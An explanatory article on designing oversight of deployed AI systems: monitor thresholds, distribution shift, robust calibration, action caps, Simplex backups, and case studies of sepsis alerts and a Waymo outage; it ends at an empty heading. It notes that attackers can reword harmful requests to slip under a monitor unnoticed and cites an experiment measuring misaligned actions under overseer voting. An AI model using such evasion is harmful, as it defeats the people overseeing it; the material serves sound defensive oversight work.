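# Fixed rules and adaptive adjustment in overseeing deployed AI systems when their inputs change

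## What fixed and adaptive oversight policies are

Organisations that deploy AI systems usually monitor them. A bank that screens card payments with a classifier employs analysts to review the doubtful ones. A company with a public chatbot may run a second model to flag dangerous requests in the conversations. Monitoring is needed even when a system has been tested before release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings and that an AI system can respond differently to the same input on two occasions.

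The people who set up this monitoring choose its settings from the data they have at the time. The data later change because the customers, the attackers or the system itself change. The operator can then keep the old settings, which may no longer fit, or switch to new ones, which may fit a disturbance that is about to end.

### The parts of an oversight policy

An *oversight policy* is the monitor, threshold, human review and resulting actions by which people supervise a deployed AI system.

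The *monitor* is a classifier, test or person that scores the system's inputs, outputs or actions for risk. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) study monitors for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. They describe a monitor by the part of the record it reads, the points at which it scores, and the function that produces the score. An operator can change any of these without changing the others, for instance by giving the monitor the whole conversation instead of the latest message.

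The *threshold* is the score at or above which the monitor raises an alert. It determines the *false-positive rate*, which is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and the *detection rate*, which is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Together, the two rates are the monitor's *operating point*. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Pramod and colleagues therefore look for the highest detection rate that keeps the false-positive rate under a set limit, and they tie the threshold to the number of false alarms that human reviewers can handle.

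Next, a person reviews the alert and judges whether it is real. The operator may then block the request, suspend an account or switch to a *fallback*, a safer action for when the monitor or the system can't be trusted, such as declining to answer or handing the case to a person. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) separate oversight, which detects and reviews, from control, which intervenes, and argue that oversight can prevent harm only where some control exists. An oversight policy in the wider sense includes both.

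These parts depend on each other. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, criticise earlier work for treating the burden of a human check as fixed. A team of analysts works at a limited rate, so each case sent to them delays the ones behind it. A threshold that suits a single case can therefore be a poor choice for the service as a whole.

### A running example

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 0.5% are harmful. That makes 500 harmful requests and 99,500 harmless ones. The monitor's scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0, its scores for harmful requests follow one with mean 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The operator sets the threshold at 2.326, because 1% of a standard normal distribution lies above that value. Writing Z for a standard normal variable, a day's alerts are:

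- false alerts: 99,500 × P(Z ≥ 2.326) = 99,500 × 0.01 ≈ 995
- true alerts: 500 × P(Z ≥ 2.326 − 3) = 500 × 0.75 ≈ 375

Reviewers receive about 1,370 alerts a day, 27% of them real, and 125 harmful requests go unnoticed. These figures are invented, and real scores are rarely so tidy. Most alerts are false even at a 1% false-positive rate because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones. Pramod and colleagues use a false-positive limit of 10% in their experiments, which would allow this service nearly 10,000 false alerts a day.

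Researchers often summarise a monitor by its *AUROC*, the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Here it is about 0.98. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it does not measure the workload.

### From frozen to continuously adjusted

Under a *fixed policy*, the operator sets the monitor, the threshold and the rules for review and action before deployment, usually with a margin for bad conditions, and then leaves them unchanged. The number of alerts can still change from day to day. An *adaptive policy* changes its thresholds, monitors or actions in response to data from deployment. In practice, policies range from fully fixed to fully adaptive.

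*READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents for businesses, uses fixed thresholds. It selects them on development data, freezes them, and then checks them on 375 separate cases. The thresholds also depend on an assumed success rate for human review, which can change after they are frozen. Lowering that assumed rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to a person by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%, and 311 of the 496 policies then sent every case to review.

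A slightly more adaptive policy is to change the threshold on a schedule. Every month, for example, an operator might replace the *calibration set*, the stored cases used to compute the threshold, and then recompute it. This kind of *recalibration* resets a threshold or score scale using newer data, without retraining the monitor. A schedule is easy to plan around, but a shift that begins the day after a monthly recalibration goes uncorrected until the next one.

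Other policies change only when something triggers them, such as an alarm from a statistical test for drift. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction when performance moves too far from its baseline. They left open whether to check on a schedule, in response to events, or both.

The most adaptive policies change continuously. Wang and Rachev show mathematically that an operator should raise the threshold for sending cases to people as the review queue grows, and lower it as the AI becomes less reliable. Their proof assumes that the operator always knows how reliable the AI currently is, which is often unknown in a real service.

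A policy can also be more adaptive in some parts than in others. An operator may recalibrate the threshold daily within fixed limits, or keep the threshold fixed while changing the fallback.

### What can change in the data

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data on which a system or monitor was set up and the data it now meets. Write X for the input and Y for the true label, here harmful or harmless. The joint distribution splits in two ways:

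P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts what students know, sorts shifts by which of these factors changes.

In a *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a business that makes predictions from socio-economic facts about its customers. Over the years, some types of customer become more common.

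In a *label shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. In the running example, the harmful share might double to 1%, while harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before. The operating point would not move. Alerts would rise only to about 1,740 a day, but missed harmful requests would double to 250.

In *concept drift*, P(Y | X) changes, so the same input now needs a different label. Webb and colleagues give the example of a tax reform, after which facts about a taxpayer that used to indicate compliance may no longer do so. According to the study of student software, this is perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what a classifier is trained to estimate.

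The names vary widely between papers, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists "prior-probability shift" as another name for label shift, whereas Webb and colleagues use it for a change in P(Y | X).

Input changes are more complicated for agents, because an agent's actions affect what it encounters next. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide each step of an agent's interaction into the starting state, what the agent observes, how its actions take effect, how the environment responds, and the reward. They also distinguish changes that occur between training and deployment from those that occur while the agent is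 running. In published benchmarks and their own small grid-world experiments, the ranking of learning methods depended on which component had changed. No method did best under every type of change, so good results under one type are weak evidence about performance under another.

### Sudden or gradual, passing or lasting

Shifts also differ in speed. Webb and colleagues contrast a market crash, in which share prices shift to a new pattern almost at once, with a recession, in which they do so slowly. How quick a change must be to count as sudden depends on the application. A *shock* is a sudden, large distribution shift, which may be temporary.

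*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) calls a slow change "gradual" when the old and new processes coexist for a period, and "incremental" when a single process alters slightly at each step. *Active learning for data streams* (2023), a survey, notes that incremental drift is very hard to detect during the transition because neighbouring observations hardly differ.

How long a change lasts matters as much when choosing a policy. Webb and colleagues describe "blip" drift, in which a new pattern very briefly replaces the usual one, such as in online sales on Cyber Monday. A model that adjusts to the blip can lose accuracy afterwards if nothing restores the earlier version. Other patterns recur, such as seasonal ones.

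An experiment in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) shows that an adaptive policy can handle a temporary shift badly if it adjusts too slowly. Over 300 cases, the probability of misaligned behaviour jumped from 0.2 to 0.8 at case 100 and fell back to 0.2 at case 200. One adaptive policy had ten automated overseers vote on each candidate action and refitted their voting threshold on the entire history, aiming for a misalignment rate of 5%. The threshold moved too slowly, so the misalignment rate reached 18.2% in the bad phase and stayed high after the shift ended. The paper's own method, which is also adaptive but updates its setting more directly, reached 6.1% in the bad phase. The slower policy was a baseline for that method to beat, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other settings.

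When a shock begins, the operator usually cannot tell whether it will pass.

### Failures that raise no alarm

A policy can stop working without any visible sign, mainly because of *label delay*, the time before the true answer for a case becomes known. A bank, for example, may learn of a fraud only when the customer complains. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that true labels after deployment are often late, expensive or missing. Reviewers label only the cases above the threshold, so nobody looks at the harmful requests below it.

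Suppose attackers in the running example find wording that lowers the scores of harmful requests by 1. The detection rate falls from 75% to 37%, missed requests rise from 125 to 314 a day, and alerts drop from about 1,370 to 1,180 a day. Suppose instead that the attackers lose interest and send half as many harmful requests, with no change in wording. Reviewers would again see about 1,180 alerts a day, and the same share of them would be real. The operator therefore cannot tell from the alerts alone whether the monitor is missing more harmful requests or attackers are sending fewer.

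The damage builds up during the *detection delay*, the time between the start of the shift and the alarm, and then during the repair. Wang and Rachev put the lag between detecting drift and deploying a corrected model at hours to weeks, and the service still has to run during that time.

### What each policy holds steady

The first shock in the running example has the opposite effect. A new group of customers arrives overnight, and their legitimate requests use many words that the monitor associates with harm. All harmless scores rise by 1, while harmful scores don't change. At the old threshold, the false-positive rate rises to P(Z ≥ 1.326), or about 9.2%. Daily alerts increase from 1,370 to about 9,570, of which only 4% are real. The AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.92, which would still look acceptable in a report.

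Whether this is a covariate shift depends on how X is defined. If X is the text, it is a covariate shift, because the mix of requests has changed but the same texts are harmful. If X is the score, it isn't, because P(Y | X) has changed. A request scoring exactly 2.326 had a 5.7% chance of being harmful before the shock and now has a chance of about 1%. Since a threshold is applied to scores, the same threshold now corresponds to a different probability of harm.

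The operator can respond by moving the threshold, and the result depends on what the policy tries to keep constant.

| Held steady | Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Alerts a day | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2.33 | 9.2% | 75% | 9,570 | 125 |
| Workload | 3.26 | 1.2% | 40% | 1,370 | 302 |
| False-positive rate | 3.33 | 1.0% | 37% | 1,180 | 314 |

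After the shock, no threshold gives both the old workload and the old detection rate, because the two groups of scores are now two standard deviations apart instead of three. Keeping the threshold fixed gives reviewers more alerts, and it protects the public only if someone works through all 9,570 of them. Adjusting the threshold to keep the workload fixed lets more harm through.

Changing another part of the policy has different drawbacks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or bringing in more reviewers. These measures can keep detection from falling, but they delay work, reduce service or add wages.

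A limited review budget also affects some types of error more than others. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) simulated sending different shares of decisions to people. A small amount of review sharply raised precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, but further review added little. Recall, or the detection rate, rose more slowly and kept improving with extra review of borderline cases, so the main effect of a tight budget in these simulations was more missed cases.

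Some quantities are also much easier to hold steady than others. An operator can count alerts every hour and adjust the threshold until the count meets its target. Keeping the detection rate at 75% is harder because the operator needs to know how many harmful requests scored below the threshold, and the labels for those requests arrive late or never.

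## Setting a fixed rule with a margin for shocks

To choose the margin for a fixed policy, an operator plans for a bad case in four steps:

1. Name the shifts that the policy should survive.
2. Put a bound on their size.
3. Set the threshold so that the target still holds for the worst shift inside the bound.
4. Limit the damage that the system can do if a shift exceeds the bound.

The list of shifts can easily be incomplete. Wibowo and colleagues mapped a selection of studies on learning agents and found none that tested a change in how the agent observes its surroundings. The move from test data to live traffic also belongs on the list. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training), warns that curated collections of instructions can differ substantially from what real chatbot users write. A threshold set on such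 a collection may have the wrong false-positive rate from its first day in service.

### Two ways to bound a shift

Let P be the old distribution of harmless cases and Q the new one. Let A be the event that a harmless case raises an alert. The false-positive rate is then P(A) before the shift and Q(A) after it.

The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

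TV(P, Q) = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)|

If this distance is at most e, then Q(A) ≤ P(A) + e for every event A, so no rate can rise by more than e. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves such a bound on the error rate of its thresholds. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) proves one for false alerts from a tool that screens for AI-written text. It adds that the bound holds on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, but may fail for the one they drew.

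An added e is large relative to a small target rate. With e at 5%, the running example's 1% false-positive rate could rise to 6%, or nearly 6,000 false alerts a day. No threshold guarantees a rate below 5%, because the bound allows one in twenty new cases to be anything. The bound can also be very loose. The earlier shock, which raised every harmless score by 1, has a total variation distance of 0.38, so the bound allows a false-positive rate of 39%, while the true rate was 9.2%.

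The other bound limits growth instead. Suppose that no case x becomes more than G times as likely, so that Q(x) ≤ G × P(x). Adding up over all the cases in A gives

Q(A) = Σ Q(x) ≤ G × Σ P(x) = G × P(A)

A rate is then at most G times its old value. If a group of customers grew from a fifth of harmless traffic to all of it, each of their requests would be five times as likely as before, so G = 5 covers that change and any smaller increase in the group's share. The bound does not cover new kinds of requests, because it assumes that a request with no chance of appearing in the old data still has none, however large G is.

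### What the margin costs

To guarantee a false-positive rate of 1% at G = 5, the operator calibrates at 1% ÷ 5 = 0.2%. The threshold rises from 2.326 to 2.878, and the detection rate on an ordinary day falls from 75% to P(Z ≥ 2.878 − 3), or about 55%. The service misses 226 harmful requests a day instead of 125, whether or not a shock occurs.

| G | Calibrated false-positive rate | Threshold | Detection rate | Harmful requests missed a day | False-positive rate if harmless scores rise by 1 |
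|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no margin) | 1.0% | 2.33 | 75% | 125 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 2.58 | 66% | 168 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 2.88 | 55% | 226 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% | 268 | 1.8% |

The last column applies the earlier shock to each threshold. Even G = 10 isn't enough to keep the rate at 1%, because raising every score by 1 makes the highest scores much more than ten times as likely. But with G = 5, reviewers would face about 3,000 false alerts a day during the shock instead of 9,200. Holding the rate at exactly 1% would cut detection to 37%, as calculated earlier. An adaptive policy that raises its threshold in time has this lower detection only while the shock lasts, whereas a fixed policy has it every day.

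A stricter target also needs more calibration data. If the operator sets the threshold just above the highest of n harmless scores, the chance that the true false-positive rate still exceeds p is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 150 cases and p = 1%, that chance is 22%. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) likewise concludes that 150 normal images can't certify a 1% rate with 95% confidence. Reaching that confidence takes 299 harmless cases for a 1% rate and 1,497 for a 0.2% rate. These figures assume that the cases are independent and the scoring software stays the same, so the operator needs to check the threshold again after a software update.

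All of this protects harmless users and the reviewers' time, but it doesn't limit missed harm, as *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) points out for detectors of unsafe content. Suppose the operator wants to guarantee that the monitor misses at most 25% of harmful requests, again with G = 5 but now applied to the harmful cases. The operator must then calibrate for 5% misses, which sets the threshold at 3 − 1.645 = 1.355. On an ordinary day the monitor would catch 95% of harmful requests, but reviewers would receive about 9,200 alerts. If attackers found wording that lowered harmful scores by 1, misses would rise to 26%, just outside the guarantee, compared with 63% at the original threshold.

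A margin against false alarms therefore moves the threshold up to 2.88, and the same margin against missed harm moves it down to 1.36. No threshold on this monitor gives both guarantees, so the operator has to either choose which error to guard against or find a monitor that separates the two groups better.

### The general forms

The calculation with G is a simple case of *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO), a method for choosing the decision that does best in the worst case. The planner first specifies an ambiguity set U, which contains every distribution that the planner wants to guard against. For a decision θ with loss L, DRO then solves

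minimise over θ the value of max over Q in U of E_Q[L(θ, X)]

where E_Q is the average when the data X follow Q. In the running example, U contains every distribution under which no harmless case is more than G times as likely as before. The operator wants the lowest threshold that keeps the false-positive rate within 1% for all of them.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to draw the boundary of U. Planners can restrict moments such as the mean, or use a statistical divergence, which compares probabilities case by case. They can also use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The choice of distance can matter as much as the limit set on it. For example, raising every harmless score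 by 1 gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, but so does moving 1% of the scores by 100, so a threshold that is safe against everything within that distance has to be extremely high.

*Conformal prediction* starts from stored scores instead of a set of distributions. If n scores from harmless calibration cases and one new harmless score are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1. If the operator has 999 stored scores and sets the threshold at the 990th from the lowest, the new score has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it. This argument needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but it fails after a shift because the old and new scores are no longer exchangeable.

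*Robust conformal prediction* repairs the guarantee for shifts up to a chosen size. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, consider every new distribution within a divergence ρ of the old one and ask how high the threshold must be for the worst of them. They prove that the answer is an ordinary quantile of the old scores, taken at a stricter level. The stricter level depends on the target, the type of divergence and ρ, but not on the data, so a computer can find it with a quick search. For the chi-squared divergence, which limits the average of ½(Q(x)/P(x) − 1)² under P, a false-positive rate p can grow to at most

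p + √(2ρ × p × (1 − p))

With ρ = 0.01, keeping the running example's rate within 1% means calibrating at about 0.27%, which leaves a detection rate of 59%.

Cauchois and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers that output a set of possible labels. They used new test images that other researchers had collected by following the original datasets' collection procedures. With ordinary conformal prediction, the set contained the true label 88% of the time instead of the intended 95% on the new CIFAR-10 images, and 80% instead of 90% on the new ImageNet images. The robust versions' sets contained the true label more often and were not much larger. This drawback is much smaller than the one in the running example, but repeating the same collection procedure is also a mild shift.

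Others have tried to make the margin less wasteful by describing the shift more precisely. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats changes in P(X) separately from changes in P(Y | X), instead of guarding against the worst joint change. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a version in which every score can change slightly and a small share can change by any amount.

### Recent tests of fixed thresholds

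Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a fixed threshold can still work after moderate shifts, especially with some slack, but fails after severe ones. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, used thresholds that limit how often a summary leaves out important content. When thresholds certified on one dataset were applied to another, the violation rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 combinations and reached 15.5% in the other. The slack came from a cautious certification method, not from planning for these shifts, and the transferred thresholds were inefficient for the new data.

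*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) studies a detector for manipulated images, with a threshold set for 5% false positives. Under mild changes in brightness and contrast, the false positive rate stayed close to 5%. Under heavy pixelation and noise, the detector flagged too many harmless images, but resetting the threshold on similarly degraded images brought the rates back to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

*C-GRPO* (2026), which presents a training method for language models, took thresholds calibrated on school-level mathematics problems and tested them on much harder science questions. Coverage remained well above the minimum guaranteed by the total variation bound. This result favors the threshold, but it also suggests that an operator who planned with that bound would have set a larger margin than this shift required.

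These experiments applied thresholds from one dataset to another or deliberately altered images. They are weaker evidence about live services, where attackers can look for shifts the margin doesn't cover.

### Limits that need no forecast

The fourth step of the procedure limits what the system can do, whatever its inputs are. If an AI system can take at most n actions a day and each can cause a loss of at most h, the daily loss is at most n × h. This limit does not depend on any probability. For example, an AI agent that may issue 200 refunds a day of up to $50 each can lose at most $10,000 a day, even if every request is fraudulent and the monitor catches none of them.

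Engineers have long used *action caps* of this kind. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) gives the example of a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too large. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes limits on a vehicle's speed and its distance from obstacles, for cases where it is hard to write equations covering every unsafe situation. In normal times, a cap inconveniences people with unusual but legitimate needs. A customer who is owed $80, or who asks after the 200th refund, has to wait for a person.

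*Narrow permissions* restrict the kinds of action instead of their number or size. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates them with a fast sorting program that nobody has been able to verify. A small verified program lets it rearrange the items in a list, but not add, change or delete any. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes giving a learned controller full authority only while the assumptions behind its safety case hold. Narrow permissions prevent the system from doing some useful work that it could have done with wider ones. The refund agent might be able to correct a customer's bank details, for example, but a person now has to do it.

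*Abstention* means that the system declines to answer or act. A blanket rule, such as never answering questions about drug doses, needs no forecast. A system that abstains when an input looks unfamiliar can abstain needlessly, because unfamiliar inputs often do no harm. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart and then changed the physics of the simulation. Under many settings, the cart moved very differently than in training while the pole stayed safely upright. Abstaining there would have stopped a controller that still worked. They prefer to predict safety violations directly, with a threshold that keeps updating during operation.

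A rule that abstains based on a score can also fail under the shift it was meant to handle. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) shows that if the rule filters out a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones, the error rate among the remaining answers rises. Suppose a system would answer 900 questions correctly and 100 wrongly. If a shift makes it abstain on half of the questions it would get right and a fifth of those it would get wrong, it gives 450 correct and 80 wrong answers, and its error rate rises from 10% to about 15%.

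### A simple backup: the Simplex architecture

Some machines, such as aircraft, can't just stop when their automatic controller abstains. For these, control engineers use the *Simplex architecture*, which Sha and colleagues developed so that factories and defence systems could install new software without shutting down. A complex controller with good performance but no safety guarantee normally runs the machine, a simple and well-understood controller serves as a backup, and a monitor switches control between them.

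The monitor's rule depends on the state of the machine. Sha and colleagues distinguish operational states, in which the machine does its job, from mishap states, which involve damage or injury, with hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. For a pendulum, Nesti and colleagues estimate the region from which the simple controller is certain to restore balance, and use its boundary to decide when to switch.

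In Sha's account, the monitor rejects any command that might take the machine outside the stability margin and allows the rest. It doesn't need to assess whether a command is the best one or why the complex controller issued it. The protection may therefore remain in place even when a new kind of input causes the complex controller to make errors.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school of thought that puts most of the verification work into the simple parts (the backup, the monitor and the switching logic) so that engineers can use an advanced controller they cannot verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe. In one of the paper's case studies, this method prevented collisions in groups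 of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks steering them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

The Boeing 777 shows how a margin for shocks restricts a system in normal times. Sha describes the aircraft as having a sophisticated controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. While the sophisticated controller is in charge, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary one can stabilise, which rules out any manoeuvre that only the sophisticated one could handle. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can also make a machine unstable. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a variant in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks.

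For a chatbot or a software agent, the backup is easy to provide, since it can be a standard refusal or a person. The switch is harder to copy because a conversation has no measure of how close it is to causing harm that is as clear as the speed and distance a vehicle's monitor can measure. The switch would often have to rely on the same scores that a shift can distort.

### If the bound is a guess

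Nobody can prove from old data that G = 5 is large enough. Long and colleagues' method takes the size of the shift as given, and Cauchois and colleagues call the right level of robustness perhaps the most glaring open question in their work. They suggest finding the worst-performing part of the existing data, for example among groups that make up at least a third of it, and guaranteeing the target there. Restricting the data to a third makes no case more than three times as likely, so this resembles choosing G = 3. It protects against a change in the mix of cases already seen, but not against an attack that nobody has tried yet. Measuring the shift after deployment won't quickly show whether G is large enough either. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* notes that a small sample from deployment can't certify the total variation distance for documents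 of unrestricted kinds.

An operator can make the guess less arbitrary by testing several guesses. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends robust decision making, a planning method that tests each candidate strategy on hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails. The table of margins above is a small version of this test, with four thresholds and one shock.

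The better reply to the objection is that action limits don't depend on the bound. The refund agent's $10,000 limit holds whether G is 5 or 500, and it also covers attacks that no one imagined. To set it, the operator must judge how much it can afford to lose in a day, which is easier than forecasting what customers and attackers will do. The limit works only if software outside the agent enforces it and the operator has correctly judged how much harm each action could do. A $50 refund sent by mistake loses at most $50, but the harm from a medical record sent by mistake has no obvious maximum, so the operator needs narrow permissions for such actions instead.

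Limits on action also permit any loss up to the cap, and the losses add up if nobody notices them. At $10,000 a day, an undetected fraud could cost $300,000 in a month.

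## Planning human review for a surge in alerts

An operator can stop a fraud only after somebody notices it, often a reviewer working through alerts. In the running example, 1,370 alerts arrive on an average day, so the operator might hire enough reviewers to handle 1,500. If requests triggered alerts independently, the daily count would have a standard deviation of about √1,370 ≈ 37 and would exceed 1,500 only about once in ten years.

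A distribution shift breaks this independence, because one cause raises the scores of many requests on the same day. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) borrows two terms from hospital quality control. Common-cause variation is the predictable variability of a system, and special-cause variation is an unexpected change in it. An operator's records of ordinary days describe only common-cause variation, so a review team sized from them can be far too small when a shift occurs.

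### How long a backlog lasts

Suppose the shock from the earlier example, which raises all harmless scores by 1, lasts three days. The operator keeps the old threshold, and reviewers receive 9,570 alerts a day.

- growth of the backlog: 9,570 − 1,500 = 8,070 cases a day
- backlog after three days: 3 × 8,070 = 24,210 cases
- spare capacity afterwards: 1,500 − 1,370 = 130 cases a day
- time to clear the backlog: 24,210 ÷ 130 ≈ 186 days

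The team needs six months to clear the backlog from the three-day shock. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, an alert raised just after the shock waits about 16 days (24,210 waiting cases ÷ 1,500 reviews a day). About 950 of the waiting cases are real.

In general, if a surge of S alerts a day lasts D days, normal load is N and capacity is C, then

clearing time = D × (S − C) ÷ (C − N)

The spare capacity C − N is in the denominator, so a team that is nearly fully occupied on ordinary days recovers very slowly. A team that could review 2,000 cases a day would still build up a backlog of 22,710 cases, but would clear it in 36 days. The operator could also discard the oldest alerts, since a warning about a request that the service answered two weeks ago is of little use, except for finding the account behind it.

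### Sepsis alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many US hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to warn of it. The model's score, from 0 to 100, estimates the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted at most one alert per patient per day, using a fixed score threshold of 6. They aligned the data by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

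| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

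From the week beginning 21 days before the first case to the week beginning 21 days after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while daily alerts rose by 43%. At the earlier rate of alerts per patient, the remaining 6,634 patients would have triggered only about 620 alerts a day. In the week beginning 7 days after the first case, there were still slightly fewer alerts than normal, but the share of patients with an alert had started to rise. A hospital that counted only alerts would have noticed the change later than one that also calculated alerts per patient.

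The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses reported that there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) calls the alerts spurious and explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. It also reports that the hospital's clinical AI committee took the model out of use.

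It is less clear how many of the extra alerts were false. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they note that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients on the wards. So some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The nurses had too many alerts whether or not they were correct. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote both papers, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals have a limited capacity to respond to alerts. The pandemic also kept the reviewers busy with other work, since more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

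Pausing the model relieved the nurses but shifted risk to patients whose sepsis it would have flagged. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an idea of how many detections a hospital could lose this way. At the study's chosen threshold, the model detected 62% of sepsis cases, with six false alerts for every true one. But clinicians might have noticed many of those cases without the model, and Wong and colleagues point out that nobody had yet shown that sepsis warning systems reliably improve patients' outcomes.

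### Robotaxis at dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025, a power outage affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that its cars wait until an assistant has dealt with the request.

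Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. The checks were a fixed policy with a margin for safety, and the fleet had since outgrown that policy.

Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume and the assistants answered more slowly. At 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

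According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some cars stopped more than once, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the stops as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, which SFCTA puts at 63 or more, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the unanswered requests.

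Much of the harm was to people outside the company. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a March 2026 hearing that the city's emergency department called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. The outage had overloaded both the hotline and the remote assistants.

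Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That may be ample as long as the cars send their requests at different times, but outsiders can't check this. None of the seven companies that answered a US senator's inquiry disclosed how often assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

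Waymo has since added an internal alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that its staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information, so they request fewer confirmations during an outage and return to the usual rule afterwards. This makes the policy more adaptive, but it also means that more cars cross dark intersections without a human check. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives described a new triage system for operational problems, but SFCTA notes that they declined to say when the company would have more capacity.

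### Possible responses and who pays for them

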